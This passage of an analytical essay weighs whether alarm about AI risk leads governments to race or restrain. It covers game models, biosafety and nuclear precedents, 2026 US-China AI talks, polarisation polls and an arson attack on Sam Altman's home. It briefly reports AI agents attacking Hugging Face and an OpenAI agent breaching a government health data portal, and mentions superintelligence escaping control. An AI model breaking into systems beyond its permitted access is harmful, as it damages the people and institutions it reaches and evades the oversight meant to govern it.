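The median researcher's estimate of 5 to 10 per cent is far below 45 per cent, so on these payoffs a government that trusted the experts would race. But Grace invented the payoffs to illustrate her point, and she noted that extinction would be a loss far greater than ten times the price of the research. If disaster meant a loss of 1,000 for each side, a lone builder should stop once the chance of disaster reached about 0.9 per cent. The upper threshold would stay at 90 per cent, because in this game a second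 builder does not make disaster any more likely, so abstaining while a rival builds does nothing to prevent it.

In reality, a second builder probably adds danger by making both sides hurry, and a country that drops out can still make its rival's AI safer. Grace allowed for this in a more complicated model, in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed. In one example, unaligned AI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom. The rival puts all its effort into speed and is somewhat more likely to misuse a victory. A side that puts all its effort into safety gives up a 50 per cent chance of winning, but half of its safety work also benefits the rival. In the model this side should choose safety, contrary to what most people would expect, because it's better for the rival to win with half the possible safety than for either side to win with none.

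In the simple game, the better choice at 7 per cent is the opposite one, so nobody should treat the thresholds as estimates for real governments. Grace called her models flawed and claimed only that it is far from obvious whether a country should speed up. Some of her friends still thought racing was worthwhile if there was even a small chance of surviving, since so much would depend on whose values shaped the future. She replied that any humans who succeeded in controlling such AI would probably have a similar chance of creating a good world. People who agree on the danger will still disagree about racing if they disagree about how much it matters who controls the AI.

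### How governments treated earlier dangers

Past cases matter more than invented payoffs, which can support almost any conclusion. Wentworth challenged Critch to explain why governments would jointly prevent dangerous AI when they had not banned gain-of-function research. Habryka called this the most important question to ask about Critch's plan.

Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) begins in early 2012, when American officials called the virologist Michael Imperiale to Maryland to read two draft papers. The papers described attempts to alter a lethal bird flu virus in ways that might let it spread among humans. A foreign government considered one of the papers too risky to post or attach to an email. The officials who had funded the work called it vital for preparing for a pandemic, while some scientists wondered whether it could cause one.

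According to *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* in The New Atlantis, experts argued about gain-of-function research for years, mostly in journals and government agencies, and in May 2024 the government released a framework for balancing its risks and benefits. In July, Wolinetz (2024) told the Senate that American policies on risky biological research had responded to whatever threat seemed obvious at the time, but that each had taken years of committees, reports and public comment. The new framework was still in its early stages when Trump won his second term with advisers who wanted a ban. The executive order that followed covers "dangerous" gain-of-function research that could have significant consequences for society (Wain-Hobson, *Biosomething*).

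When Wentworth asked his question in 2022, a decade of expert alarm and a pandemic that may have started in a laboratory had not led to a ban on gain-of-function research. The later order suggests that governments can eventually restrict dangerous research, though perhaps only after a disaster. They may also do it clumsily. The campaign group Biosafety Now's *Crossing the line* quotes House spending bills that would have barred federal money from supporting gain-of-function research "directly or indirectly". The American Society for Microbiology objected that the term covers much harmless work, so a ban might cover far more than Congress intended, or less. Lawmakers who want to ban superintelligence have the same trouble defining it.

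AI would be harder to restrict than gain-of-function research in one respect. Gain-of-function research earns little money and gives a country no obvious lead over its rivals, so countries lose little by giving it up. AI companies earn billions, and governments want AI for their armies. But alarm about gain-of-function experiments doesn't seem to have made governments compete to do more of them. The case is evidence that officials are slow, which is a different problem from the valley.

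One of the replies to Wentworth pointed to American limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. These limits show that officials take AI seriously enough to give up sales by some of the country's most valuable companies, but they restrain a rival and not American developers. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department tightened them, including for chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said China had ordered few of the H200 chips it may still buy under licence because it was trying to develop its own. He thought China was probably many years behind.

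Such controls could make restraint easier. In Grace's game, a government can safely abstain if it knows that its rival cannot build, and officials who learn to track chips could later help verify a treaty. But the American government has used the controls to protect its lead and has not slowed down. Chinese officials may also take the controls as proof that the United States is racing. China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the November rules, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

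Nuclear weapons give one example of failed restraint and one of success. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to place atomic energy under international control. Leaders on both sides knew how destructive the bomb was, but the Americans wanted inspections in place before they gave up their weapons, and the Soviet Union wanted the weapons gone first. The writer on the EA Forum blames the failure on national security thinking. The standoff also resembles the middle range of Grace's game, where both sides might prefer that nobody build but neither will risk being the only one to abstain.

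The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 held for three decades, until the United States left it in 2002. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against nuclear missiles because each feared that good defences would encourage the other to strike first or build more missiles. National security can therefore lead to restraint, even when neither side cares about humanity as a whole. President Reagan's "Star Wars" missile defence programme reopened the argument in the 1980s. The writer thinks its supporters mostly won but might have lost.

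By the time of the treaty, both countries already had enough missiles to destroy each other, so neither could hope to win by moving faster. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel discussion that the United States is ahead in AI and that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Each therefore has something to gain from racing, which is closer to the situation in 1946.

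The writer also says that American security officials consistently favoured the view that a nuclear war would not cause a nuclear winter, in which smoke blocks sunlight and crops fail around the world. If nuclear winter were likely, even a successful attack could have ruined the attacker. Advocates should worry that officials who already see AI as a contest with China might similarly discount evidence that AI endangers everyone. It may therefore matter a great deal whether officials hear about the danger before or after they adopt that view.

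### Washington's race

The White House called its 2025 plan for AI *Winning the Race*, and some people in Washington wanted a government crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. But the writer on the EA Forum thought securitisation was weak, because officials were mostly thinking of a general competition over technology and were still arguing about ordinary questions such as how much economic advantage the country should seek.

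Trump has kept to that policy through the incidents of 2026. In November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good", though it had some bad elements, and that he opposed any "globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The next day he repeated to reporters that whoever wins at AI wins. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, also reports that Trump would accept reasonable regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". On 30 September Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the armed forces' use of AI and drones.

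Trump talks about superintelligence more than any previous president, but he uses the word for AI in general, so his use of it is weak evidence of what he expects. His remarks fit the part of Grace's game in which a government sees a large prize and little danger and should therefore build. They do not show that warnings about AI risk led him to this view, since money and rivalry with China would have given him reasons to race even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction. Vance's case better supports the fear that alarm leads to a race, because he had read a detailed warning and still worried about what China would do if America paused.

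The administration also does not behave as if AI were a struggle for survival. It has licensed the sale of H200 chips to its main rival and discussed joint rules with it, which a government that believed this would be unlikely to do. If there is a valley, the United States may be only at its edge, and a president who took superintelligence more seriously could move toward either restraint or a race.

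The attack on Hugging Face in July was an early test of the effect of a warning shot. The writer on the EA Forum had predicted that a warning shot would help only if people saw AI itself as the danger. If they blamed terrorists, China or careless use, supporters of faster development could argue that the only defence against bad AI was more AI. Bessent made almost the same argument in November, when he claimed that any AI-based attack came from "the Chinese models" and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. Yet American AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

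People on LessWrong had disagreed about how to prepare for a warning shot. One expected governments to respond by investing heavily in the dangerous systems and keeping them away from criminals, unless somebody had already explained that the systems themselves might turn on everyone. Another doubted that any government would commit to drastic measures on theoretical grounds, but agreed that talking about extinction beforehand could help officials respond more coherently when something did happen.

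The events of 2026 give some support to both restraint and a race. Burnham, whom the AI Security Institute had briefed, cited the loss of human control and sought an international agreement, while Sanders used the incidents to justify a ban. Bessent used the threat of AI attacks to argue for staying ahead. Politicians' existing beliefs seem to have influenced how they interpreted the year's events, which is a reason to explain the danger in advance. But Britain is unlikely to win the race, so Burnham has little to lose by asking others to slow down, and his example is weak evidence of what a frightened American president would do.

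### The talks with China

Washington and Beijing also began discussing AI risk that autumn, while still competing. In mid-September, Bessent said the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Scoop*). After Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The White House expected the next exchange by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

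*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which are nearly identical except that the Americans called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the Chinese called them the AI Dialogue. Beijing said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but did not adopt it. More importantly, the announcement gave no date for opening the channel for communicating about AI incidents, and did not define which incidents would count or what information each side would share, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out.

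Filling those gaps would require rules for reporting incidents as well as a telephone line. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to tell each other about, and probably employ technical staff to handle the reports. He thought an AI agent that broke into websites in either country would be likely to trigger a report. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to cover serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital. McGuire thought relations between the two countries might not allow much more than the modest results of the September summit.

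On 10 November Bessent set out somewhat larger aims. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the more complicated of Grace's models, shared safety work of this kind makes it sensible to slow down against a rival who is racing. Testing methods are less sensitive to share than methods for building a model, though a good test can also reveal what a country's best systems can do.

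Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour, their third meeting of the year, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both countries wanted moderate regulation for safety.

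The military agreement does not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments have not explained how it would work or be monitored, and that they still have to decide which operations count as major. The agreement could make a faulty system less likely to start a war. It would not stop a company from building superintelligence, or stop a superintelligence from escaping control, because either could happen without an order to an army.

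By late November, neither government seems to have announced that the incident channel was working or that officials had held a separate session of the dialogue. The presidents did discuss AI within the promised month, and they were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. So far the talks have produced an unwritten understanding and a plan for a hotline, but neither country has agreed to build anything more slowly. Bessent said the military agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that the United States "must stay ahead".

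Alarm probably helped bring about the talks, since they followed months of incidents and weeks of calls for regulation. In that sense it led to a little restraint, but it did not end the race. The incident channel could still matter if it made each side less suspicious of the other, because the copying in Grace's game depends on suspicion. The tighter chip rules that Washington issued three days before the Shenzhen meeting probably increased that suspicion.

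Grace suggested in 2022 that if only fear of China keeps the United States from restraining itself, China is in an excellent position to reduce the danger, because it could propose that both slow down and expect the Americans to agree. Xi has instead publicly called for more open-source AI, offered to help developing countries build up their own capabilities, and proposed a shared open-source community for the BRICS countries, according to The Daily Jagran. These plans would share the benefits of AI more widely but also put powerful systems into more hands, much as OpenAI's founders once intended. Trump now objects to slowing down because he fears losing trillions of dollars, as well as because of China, so he might turn down a Chinese offer even if he trusted it.

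## Do mass campaigns bring polarisation, violence or bad laws?

President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, while Senator Sanders wants to outlaw superintelligence. Critics of mass campaigning fear that voters will follow such leaders until the two parties cannot agree on anything about AI. They also fear that a few frightened people will turn to violence, and that legislators will try to calm the rest with laws that leave the risk of extinction unchanged or even increase it.

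### How Americans split over climate change

In 1990 Republicans and Democrats worried about the environment almost equally. *A Cooling Climate for Change?* (Guber, 2013) compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 that asked Americans how much they worried about six environmental problems, including global warming. Guber combined each person's answers into a worry score from 0 to 18. With age, education, income, race and gender held constant, a liberal Democrat scored about one point higher than a conservative Republican in 1990, two points in 2000 and four and a half in 2010. By then the parties were further apart on global warming than on any other national problem in the poll, including health care and illegal immigration.

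Scientists were becoming more certain in the same years. The United Nations' climate panel reported in 2007 that the evidence of warming was "unequivocal". Yet from 1998 to 2008 the share of Republicans who thought warming had already begun fell from 47 to 41 per cent, while the share of Democrats rose from 46 to 76 per cent.

Guber argues that people take their views on such subjects from politicians they trust. She draws on the political scientist John Zaller, who argued that the public divides when leaders disagree along party lines. If so, people move apart only once they have learned which side their party is on. In the 2010 poll, Democrats who said they understood global warming well worried more about it than other Democrats, while Republicans who said so worried less than other Republicans. This fits her explanation, but people were rating their own understanding, and a Republican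 who had dismissed the problem may have felt that he understood it well.

Guber was tempted to conclude that Al Gore, the former Democratic vice-president who made the film *An Inconvenient Truth*, had emboldened his opponents. Merkley and Stecula (2020) give this idea some support in *Party Cues in the News*. They combined nearly 200 polls from 1986 to 2014 with a computer analysis of news coverage, and found that climate scepticism rose and fell with what party leaders, especially Democrats, said in the news. They also ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans, and concluded that many Republicans became sceptical in reaction to Democrats. A politician who promotes a true warning can therefore make the other party's voters less likely to believe it. But Gore can't be the whole explanation, because Guber found that worry about air and water pollution fell along with worry about warming, and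 a deep recession had given people other things to think about.

### Whether AI is going the same way

Seth Herd, who studied cognitive biases before he turned to AI safety, used Guber's findings as a warning in *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, written after Microsoft's Bing chatbot had alarmed its users. He expected more such scares. He blamed the climate split mainly on motivated reasoning, in which people find it easier to think of arguments for beliefs their friends will approve of. Beliefs about AI risk were still weak and did not yet follow party lines, so he thought campaigners had a chance to win people's trust before that changed.

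Herd advised them to show respect, give listeners time to think and avoid sounding more certain than they could justify. He wrote that a busy person who hears Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at 99 per cent will decide he is crazy without waiting to hear the assumptions behind the figure. This is good advice for a conversation, but it doesn't address Guber's explanation, which depends on who is speaking. Even a courteous campaign could still divide the public if the leaders of only one party took it up.

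Pew Research Center has tracked how many Americans are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life since 2021, most recently in *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). The figures for each party include independents who lean towards that party.

| Year | Republicans (%) | Democrats (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45 | 31 |
| 2022 | 45 | 31 |
| 2023 | 59 | 46 |
| 2024 | 55 | 46 |
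| 2025 | 50 | 51 |
| 2026 | 49 | 56 |

Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats until 2024, but in June 2026 Democrats were more worried by seven points. Most of the change came from liberal Democrats, among whom concern has risen from 45 to 63 per cent since 2023, and conservative Republicans, among whom it has fallen by 14 points. Moderates in both parties have hardly changed their views. We would expect this pattern if people follow their leaders, because committed partisans usually pay the most attention to those leaders.

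Other polls also point to a widening gap. Labow reports that in AP-NORC's September poll, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious that month, compared with 29 per cent of Republicans. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a December 2025 survey in which worry about AI had grown over two years by 13 points among liberals and 10 among Democrats, but only 7 among voters as a whole. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which draws on a mid-September survey of 2,051 adults, found that opinions about AI did not closely follow party. People who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways too.

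The parties were closer on extinction itself. In Public First's poll for Politico, 61 per cent of 2024 Trump voters and 72 per cent of Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. In each group, 17 per cent thought it almost certain, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). The gap was slightly wider on a pause, which 44 per cent of Trump voters and 58 per cent of Harris voters wanted. A month later, a poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos found that 24 per cent of Republicans and 40 per cent of Democrats saw a "high risk" of extinction. The two polls' questions differ too much to show whether the gap is growing.

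Campaigns about extinction are probably not the main reason for the reversal, and public opinion about AI would probably have begun to divide by party without PauseAI and MIRI. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the parties thought about equally well of AI companies in 2024, but that by 2026 Democrats had almost no favourable view of them and Republicans liked them more. It linked the change to Trump's support for the industry. His return to office can't explain all of it, since Republican concern had already begun to fall in 2024, but it gave Republicans a reason to trust the people in charge. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) found that 54 per cent of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, ten points more than the public as a whole, when the two parties were equally worried.

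So far neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more and 39 per cent trusted neither. In April, voters in a Fox News (2026) survey had favoured the Democrats by 51 to 46 per cent, a lead within the margin of error. But voters who trust neither party on AI today may still side with their own when Congress votes on a particular bill.

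How much a partisan split would matter depends on what campaigners want. Guber notes that some political scientists welcome clear differences between parties because they make it easier for voters to choose, and that working with both parties is often slow. A party that controls a state government doesn't need the other party's help to require companies to publish safety plans. An American treaty to halt frontier AI would need two-thirds of the Senate, which neither party is likely to hold alone, and would have to survive changes of president. Polarisation is therefore much more dangerous to MIRI's plan than to a modest testing rule.

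### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Prosecutors say that before dawn on 10 April 2026, a 20-year-old man from Texas attacked Altman's house in San Francisco and set fire to an outer gate. They allege that he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, smashed glass doors and threatened to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home* reported that the FBI called the attack planned and targeted, and that the federal prosecutor promised to treat it as domestic terrorism.

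The state charged the man with attempting to murder Altman and a security guard, and with attempted arson. In writings cited in court files, he described AI as a danger to humanity and warned of "imminent extinction", according to El Nuevo Día's *Acusado de atacar la casa del CEO de OpenAI* (2026). Police also found a document that threatened Altman and reportedly listed the names and addresses of other AI executives. He pleaded not guilty on 5 May. His public defender blamed a mental health crisis and said he had publicly supported peaceful measures against the danger, and the judge ordered a psychiatric evaluation, according to El Nuevo Día's *Hombre acusado de atacar la casa del CEO de OpenAI* (2026). In July a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). His motives are therefore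 still before the court.

He had also reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public forum over about two years, under a name taken from the holy war against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*. Transformer reported that PauseAI said after the attack that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". The Future of Life Institute also condemned the attack. Altman wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

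Talk of extinction could lead someone to violence. A person who is certain that a few companies are about to kill everyone may decide that hurting their leaders is the lesser evil. Even if they were right about the danger, violence would not reduce it. OpenAI would carry on without Altman, as would its rivals, and governments would have a reason to treat peaceful campaigners as a security problem. But it takes some skill in reasoning to see this, and a desperate person may not think through the consequences. If the prosecutors are right about the accused man's motive, his case is the clearest example so far of the competence objection, because he believed the warning and acted on it in a way that helped nobody.

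It is also very rare. By Public First's figures, more than 40 million American adults would say that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, and this is the only attack of its kind that anyone has tied to that belief. Even if most of them don't mean it, the message turns almost nobody violent. That is only partly reassuring, because one successful attack could do more damage than years of lobbying could repair.

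People can also hate AI executives without fearing extinction. Within two days of the attack, police arrested two other people for shooting at Altman's house, reportedly with no link to the first man, and later released them while the investigation continued. Strangers on Reddit and Instagram cheered the April attack, some under their full names, while people who work on AI safety condemned it. Some internet users had similarly treated the man accused of killing a health insurance executive in December 2024 as a folk hero, though that case did not involve fear of extinction. Campaigns such as McCoy's, which present AI as the project of a few unaccountable billionaires, may draw on this anger more directly than lectures about superintelligence do.

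The usual reply is that organised politics gives frightened people something lawful to do. Transformer makes this argument, citing the climate movement, which has warned of catastrophe for decades without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because climate change is gradual and has millions of contributors, so killing an executive would obviously not stop it. People who warn about superintelligence name a handful of companies and sometimes a deadline of only a few years, which gives a violent person both a target and a reason to hurry.

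The suspect's history fits either side of the argument. He had found a group that offers peaceful ways to act, and his lawyer says he had spoken up for such measures, yet the authorities say he turned to violence. But posting 34 messages on a forum in two years is very different from belonging to a local group whose members would notice that he was in trouble. His case can't show how many other angry people such groups have kept from turning to violence.

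### What an extreme wing does to a movement

Sociologists call the extreme wing of a movement its radical flank, and they disagree about whether it helps the moderates. In two online experiments published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg described the animal rights or climate movement to American participants. People supported a moderate group more if they had also heard about a group in the same movement that used radical tactics, such as destroying property, because the moderates seemed milder by comparison. Radical aims without radical tactics did not have this effect. But in earlier experiments by Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, extreme protests lowered support for the movements that staged them, mainly because people could no longer identify with the protesters.

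The same event could have both effects. After April, PauseAI might have looked more reasonable to a senator's staff while some ordinary people avoided anything to do with AI risk. Elmore's hope that outside pressure would help people negotiating inside institutions depends on the first effect, and Leicht's fear that protesters would discredit researchers depends on the second. People may also react differently to a short description in an experiment than to months of news about a real attack.

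Opinion polls are slightly reassuring. Reuters/Ipsos found about as many Americans worried about AI's threat to humanity in October 2026 as in August 2025, so the attack does not seem to have discredited the warning. The polls did not measure opinions of the campaign groups, which the attack would most likely have damaged.

### Laws against data centres

Public anger about AI has so far restricted data centres more than superintelligence, as November's local votes showed. If campaigns about AI risk led to such restrictions, campaigners share the blame for any that do harm.

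Most opponents of data centres seem to have reasons other than fear of extinction. About two-thirds of Americans opposed new data centres in the ABC poll, but only a third saw a high risk of extinction, so at least roughly half of the opponents did not see that risk as high. Party differences also suggest this. Around 60 per cent of voters supported limits on data centres regardless of party, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, although Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* describes the two attitudes as "distinct channels of opposition directed at the same thing".

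Many residents care more about money than about extinction. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports a Politico poll in which 37 per cent of people would have supported a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23 per cent if it added $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12 per cent if it added $50. Nobody who opposed a data centre for fear of extinction would change their answer over $5. A pause on grid approvals, such as Texas's in August 2026, may delay data centres even if the officials who ordered it never considered superintelligence. Fear of extinction may still have swung a few close votes, and Sanders deliberately linked it to opposition to data centres in his moratorium bill, but it would be hard to argue that these laws depended on that fear.

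Local bans on data centres may not make AI safer. A ban may only move a data centre elsewhere, and even restrictions that reduce total data-centre capacity may not slow the most dangerous work, because companies use data centres both to train new systems and to run existing ones for customers. In an invented example, a company plans to use 30 per cent of its computing power for training, but local bans leave it with a tenth less computing power than it planned. It can still do all the training it planned by raising that share to a third and serving fewer customers. A company that believes it is in a race would probably do so.

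Some restrictions could make the danger harder to control. Inspectors can watch a few large sites more easily than many small ones, so if companies spread out or moved abroad to avoid local bans, a later treaty that relied on inspections would be harder to enforce. But delay is useful if governments use it to write better rules, and a nationwide moratorium would be harder to avoid than scattered local bans. The local measures passed so far have probably done little to raise or lower the risk of extinction.

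Nuclear power is a more troubling precedent. Grace counted it among the valuable technologies that people had managed to hold back. Parts of the environmental movement helped hold it back, and many people who worry about the climate now regret that. The movement got much of what it asked for, but it made climate change, one of its own main concerns, worse, because reactors emit very little carbon dioxide. A movement against AI could do the same if, for example, it drove out the companies most willing to accept inspection, or blocked the specialised medical and scientific systems that ControlAI praises in its own statement.

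### The precautions campaigners take

Campaign groups mostly guard against violence by condemning it and by keeping their distance from people who seem to invite it. The Center for AI Safety parted with Sherman well before the April attack over his remark about burning down the labs, saying the connotation of such statements did not reflect its values. Firing a spokesman protects an organisation's name and shows its other staff where the limits are, but it doesn't silence him, and Sherman still describes AI in very strong terms. No one has shown that such measures make violence less likely. Statements issued after an attack come too late to prevent it, and there is no count of attacks that were averted.

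The precautions against polarisation are better supported, though nobody has tested them on AI either. If the public follows its leaders, campaigners should make sure that people hear the warning from both parties. ControlAI already recruits across the British parties. In September, Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, headlined the Pro-Human Assembly, a forum in Washington. A conservative who would ignore Sanders might listen to Bannon. But Bannon no longer speaks for the administration, and Zaller's theory predicts that Republicans will mostly oppose a slowdown for as long as the president does.

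Herd's first real exchange about AI risk with a close friend who had worked at DeepMind went badly. He then took a gentler approach, trying to listen and stay calm, and they found that they mainly disagreed about timing, because the friend expected dangerous AI in about thirty years, if ever. The friend did not change his mind, but they had found a question that evidence could help answer, which most arguments about climate change fail to do. However, this was a single conversation between friends, and a campaign has to reach millions of strangers.

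Campaigners can also choose demands that the parties have not yet divided over. In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. They differed over the environment, which mattered more to Democrats, and over competing with other countries, which mattered more to Republicans, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). A campaign that sticks to human control therefore has a better chance of keeping supporters in both parties than one that takes up every complaint about data centres. It would still have to persuade them to agree on a method, because a Republican can sincerely want AI under human control and think, as Bessent does, that America should stay ahead to achieve this.
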